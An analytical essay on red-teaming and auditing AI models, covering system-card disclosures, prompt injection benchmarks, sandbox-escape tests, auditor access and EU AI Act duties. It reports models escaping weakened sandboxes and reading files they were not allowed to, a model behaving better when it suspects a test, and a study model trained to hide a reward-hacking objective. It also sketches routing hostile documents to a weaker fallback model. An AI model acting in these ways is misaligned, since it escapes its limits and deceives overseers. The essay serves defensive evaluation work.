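A missing heading doesn't prove that Anthropic ran no test. A developer has good reason to keep some tests confidential, because an attacker who knows how the developer searches for poisoned data can write examples that the search will miss. The developer may also publish the results elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has headings on the security of model weights, reviews of code changes and the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment". A retailer that read only the system card could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had ignored tampering by insiders.

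The card has a heading for a review of training data, but the topics under it concern how the model behaved during training, such as whether it cheated to earn a reward, rather than material that an outsider planted.

The crowd workers both supply preference labels and carry out adversarial tests, so the same person could be an attacker at one entry point and a tester at another. In its passage on these workers, Anthropic discusses pay and welfare, but not how it would notice a dishonest label.

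Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, shows why a single verdict on security would be misleading. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test that Anthropic reports. But in coding and computer-use tasks, it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison. Whether the new model suits a deployer may therefore depend on whether the deployer worries more about hostile emails or about its own users.

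Results can also differ between tests of the same entry point, so readers' impression of a model can depend on which results are published. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports two results that Anthropic published for Claude Haiku 5.5. The model largely matched Anthropic's strongest models against adaptive injections in coding and computer use, but it did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, mostly when it operated a computer through its screen.

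Other developers have published less detail about prompt injection. VentureBeat compared their disclosures in early 2026. OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 but did not separate them by the setting the model worked in, or show how attackers' success rate rose with repeated attempts. Google reported that Gemini 3 resisted injections better than its earlier models, but gave no absolute rates. A deployer can't judge the remaining risk from a relative improvement, because halving the success rate could mean a fall from 40 per cent to 20 or from 2 per cent to 1.

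Developers' models can differ widely in how well they resist indirect prompt injection. On one benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to figures that Schneier quotes. Anthropic published the comparison and had an interest in the outcome, but the benchmark came from outside the company.

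### Tests with and without the filters

Most of the agent tests on Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 left out the safeguards that Anthropic uses in production. This is a sensible way to test how well the model alone resists attacks, but it doesn't measure what a customer would encounter. The product might be safer than the tests suggest, or a filter might fail in a way that testing the model alone can't reveal.

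A system prompt also changes the result. With a nearly final version of the system prompt from Anthropic's website, Haiku 5.5 responded harmlessly to 99.71 per cent of harmful requests. It did worse than its predecessor in longer conversations about weapons when testers used the API with no system prompt. The retailer writes its own system prompt, so neither test measured how its assistant behaves.

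An attacker using Fable may get answers from a different model than the one named on the product. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and when it blocks one about biology, Opus 5 does. A red team should record which model produced each answer. It should also check whether an attacker can get a hostile document to Opus 4.8 by including something that triggers the filter, since Opus 4.8 was easier to hijack than Opus 5 in the benchmark Schneier quotes.

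### Tests of the model's own conduct

Developers have expanded this kind of testing since the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents among the additions. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios, using a sandbox (an isolated environment for running a model's code) that it had deliberately weakened. In most scenarios, the model could complete the task only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

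Those falls are far too large to be due to chance. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, at 3.3 per cent, is about four scenarios, which is too small to be meaningful. A more serious doubt applies to all the recent figures. As Help Net Security reports, Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test might still try to escape in ordinary use.

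*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's blog commentary on the card for Mythos 5.2, says the card also has a section on the model's propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries. Programmers routinely download software from these registries, so a model that published something harmful there would be misbehaving in its developer's system and also attacking other systems through their dependencies.

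### Studies of practice and the tools red teams use

In 2024, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined published red-teaming exercises for their paper *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and found that the exercises differed in purpose, what they tested, the setting and how people used the results. They warned that red teaming could become security theatre if companies and regulators treated it as an answer to every risk. System cards are now much more detailed, but the differences between Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's disclosures show that developers still don't report to a common standard.

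Microsoft's AI red team reported in 2025, after testing more than 100 products, that attackers seldom need sophisticated methods because simple prompts and ordinary software flaws are often enough. It found one flaw, in a video-processing application, that prompting would not have revealed. The application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media tool, which allowed a malicious file to make the server send requests on the attacker's behalf.

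*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, published the same year by Majumdar and colleagues, criticises the field for concentrating on flaws in models and neglecting the systems and organisations around them. It recommends examining a system from conception to retirement, as well as attacking the model itself. The headings in Anthropic's card partly support this criticism. Anthropic goes well beyond the bare model by testing how its models behave in several kinds of software, but the card contains little about the stages before the model existed.

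One reason red teams emphasise prompting is that it takes little time. OpenAI's original system card for GPT-5 described more than 5,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 outside testers, according to VentureBeat, an average of roughly 12 hours each. A tester can learn a good deal by prompting a model for 12 hours, but could hardly get to know a developer's data pipeline in that time, let alone plant test documents, wait for a model to train on them and examine it afterwards. A few specialists may have spent much longer.

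Common tools are similarly biased toward testing running models. NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT mainly send inputs to a running model and score its outputs, so they suit the chat window and the API. PyRIT can also place a hidden instruction in a document to see whether a model follows it, and garak can check models on Hugging Face for risky file formats. Neither tool can examine a pretraining corpus or detect a dishonest annotator.

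The scanners' scores also need checking. Brokman and colleagues compared garak, PyRIT and two other open-source scanners in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) and found that the tools did not reliably recognise when an attack had succeeded. The tools have changed since then, but the retailer should still have a person read a sample of the answers, including some that the scanner marked as safe. If the scanner misses a tenth of successful attacks, it could report none in 1,000 prompts even though some had succeeded.

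### Who can test what

Even with plenty of time, a red team can only test what it can access. The next table compares the access of a hosted model's developer, the retailer that builds on the model, and an outside evaluator with only an API account.

| Entry point | Developer | Retailer | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Can search the corpus and plant markers | Can ask for the developer's results | Can only look for odd answers |
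| Fine-tuning data | Can inspect what customers upload | Can inspect its own tickets | Can upload test examples if the service accepts new customers |
| Model files | Can check every file before use | Never receives them | Never receives them |
| Chat | Can test its own chat product | Can test the finished assistant | Can test the assistant with the retailer's consent |
| API | Can test every setting and read the logs | Can test the settings it pays for | Can test the same settings as any customer |
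| Documents and tool results | Can test with simulated tools | Can test its real inbox and a copy of its refund function | Needs the retailer's tools, or a good imitation |

Nobody can test every row alone, because the developer doesn't know how the retailer handles refunds and the retailer can only examine the base model by prompting it.

Outside evaluators can sometimes get more than an API account. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave evaluators a version of the model with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both. A version that doesn't refuse lets them measure what the model can do, which is useful if an attacker might later find a way around the refusals. Measuring how hard the refusals are to get around requires the version customers will use.

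The UK AI Security Institute, METR and the evaluator Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR tested an early version that, according to thezvi, was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing the stronger version was a reasonable way to estimate an upper limit on the model's abilities, but it would have been a poor substitute for testing the released model against prompt injection, because later training can make a model more or less resistant.

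thezvi also suspects that METR could run few tests of its own and relied on something close to anecdote. Parts of METR's published summary do rest on what Anthropic told it, including the claim that the model did better than earlier ones on AI research tasks. An evaluator can reasonably use a developer's figures, as long as readers can tell which results the evaluator produced.

### An audit with different levels of access

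In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find an objective that a developer had hidden in a model. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models. It learned from documents that described invented flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then exploited flaws of this kind in its answers. They also trained it not to admit to this objective when asked.

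Four teams then looked for anything worrying about the model without knowing what the researchers had done. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the hidden objective by searching the data, questioning the model and examining its internal features. The fourth team, which had only API access, did not find it.

The result fits the argument that prompting alone is a weak test, but it comes from only four teams. If access made no difference and one team failed by chance, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with API access. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the exercise also can't show how much each helped. This matters because a developer might let auditors search its training data but refuse them access to the weights.

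A real attacker would make the search even harder. These researchers trained the model on documents that described the behaviour in plain language, so an auditor could find them by searching the data for the right words.

### How much access outsiders should have

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. White-box access lets auditors run stronger attacks, study the model's internal workings and fine-tune it to see what it can do without its safeguards. They also call for "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data, code and the developer's own test results. Outside-the-box access may be more useful for early entry points. An auditor checking whether poisoned comments could enter a corpus learns more from the filtering code than from the finished weights.

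The main objection to giving red teams more access is security. Every additional person or computer with access to the weights gives a thief another opportunity to steal them, and a developer can't take back a stolen copy. Training data may contain personal information or text that the developer has promised to keep private. A detailed description of a filter would help attackers bypass it. Batzolis and colleagues add that attackers can misuse a red team's findings, which makes its report a target too.

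The model may also put the auditor's own systems at risk. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to access. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but the harm might have been greater for an evaluator with weaker isolation or with another client's files on the same machine.

Casper and colleagues answer the security objection by proposing that auditors work under legal obligations and on secure machines, or through interfaces that let them run white-box tests without downloading the weights. This would remove much of the risk of theft, but the developer would still control the environment and could limit what the auditor sees. METR's investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had this weakness, because OpenAI set the scope and could redact the report.

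In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further by embedding outside evaluators within AI developers, and both Anthropic and OpenAI committed to doing so. An evaluator who stays for months could follow a training run and see how the developer chooses its data, which no pre-release test allows. But evaluators who depend on a developer for daily access may become reluctant to criticise it. The arrangement would be more credible if evaluators could choose their own tests and publish the results without the developer's approval.

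Testers' access should match what they are testing. The retailer can test its email inbox without the weights of its hosted model, and sharing them would create a risk for no benefit. An auditor looking for a backdoor needs the weights or the data, so a contract that offers only more API credits will not help.

### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires some of this testing. It applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. They must carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce those risks, and they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

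A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can show that they comply. It generally calls for independent outside evaluators to test such models, with exceptions, such as for a model that closely resembles one already shown to be safe. Anthropic lists the code among the rules its compliance framework covers. The testing is about systemic risks, so a developer could comply fully without checking whether its model pays false refunds.

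Article 15 comes closer to a list of entry points. It requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, against these kinds of attack:

- manipulation of training data (data poisoning)
- manipulation of pretrained components used in training (model poisoning)
- inputs designed to make a model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- exploitation of flaws in the model.

The first two items are entry points, while the confidentiality item is an attacker's goal. Prompt injection has no item of its own. A hostile email would presumably count as an input designed to make a model err, but that wording fits an altered image better than an instruction that makes an assistant misuse a tool.

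The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as software that screens job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. The retailer's support assistant probably falls into neither group, so Article 15 would be useful mainly as a checklist.

Batzolis and colleagues assigned provisions from the AI Act, NIST's risk management framework and the standard ISO/IEC 42001 to the stage where the regulated activity takes place. They found that ten of 11 early provisions shape decisions and all 22 later ones produce evidence, but this contrast depends on where they placed each provision.

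They also identify three handoffs of responsibility: from the data team to the model team, from the model team to distribution, and from the developer to the deployer. At the first handoff, no outside body verifies that the records are complete. At the last, the deployer becomes accountable for how people use and oversee the system, but usually can't see the choices that shaped it.

The paper uses its own classification of provisions and calls the mapping interpretive. Some of it is questionable. The 11 provisions it classifies as early include the AI Act's requirements for a summary of training data (Article 53) and for adversarial testing (Article 55), but elsewhere the paper describes Articles 53 to 55 as producing evidence. If so, at most nine of the 11 can shape decisions. The paper also classifies human oversight (Article 14) as producing evidence, although a developer has to design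 a system so that people can oversee it.

These corrections would reduce the contrast but not remove it. Batzolis and colleagues expect other analysts to place some provisions differently but find the same pattern, which seems likely. Their claim that enforcement is absent at the data and model layers is harder to accept, because they place Article 55 in the model layer, and the Commission can fine a developer who breaches it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

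Enforcement against the developer still doesn't give the retailer the evidence it lacks. Batzolis and colleagues call for future work on ways to certify the early stages, much as regulators already require for finished high-risk systems. In the meantime, the retailer can use its contract to ask for evidence of which tests the developer ran on its data, who ran them, on which version of the model, and whether an outsider had enough access to check.
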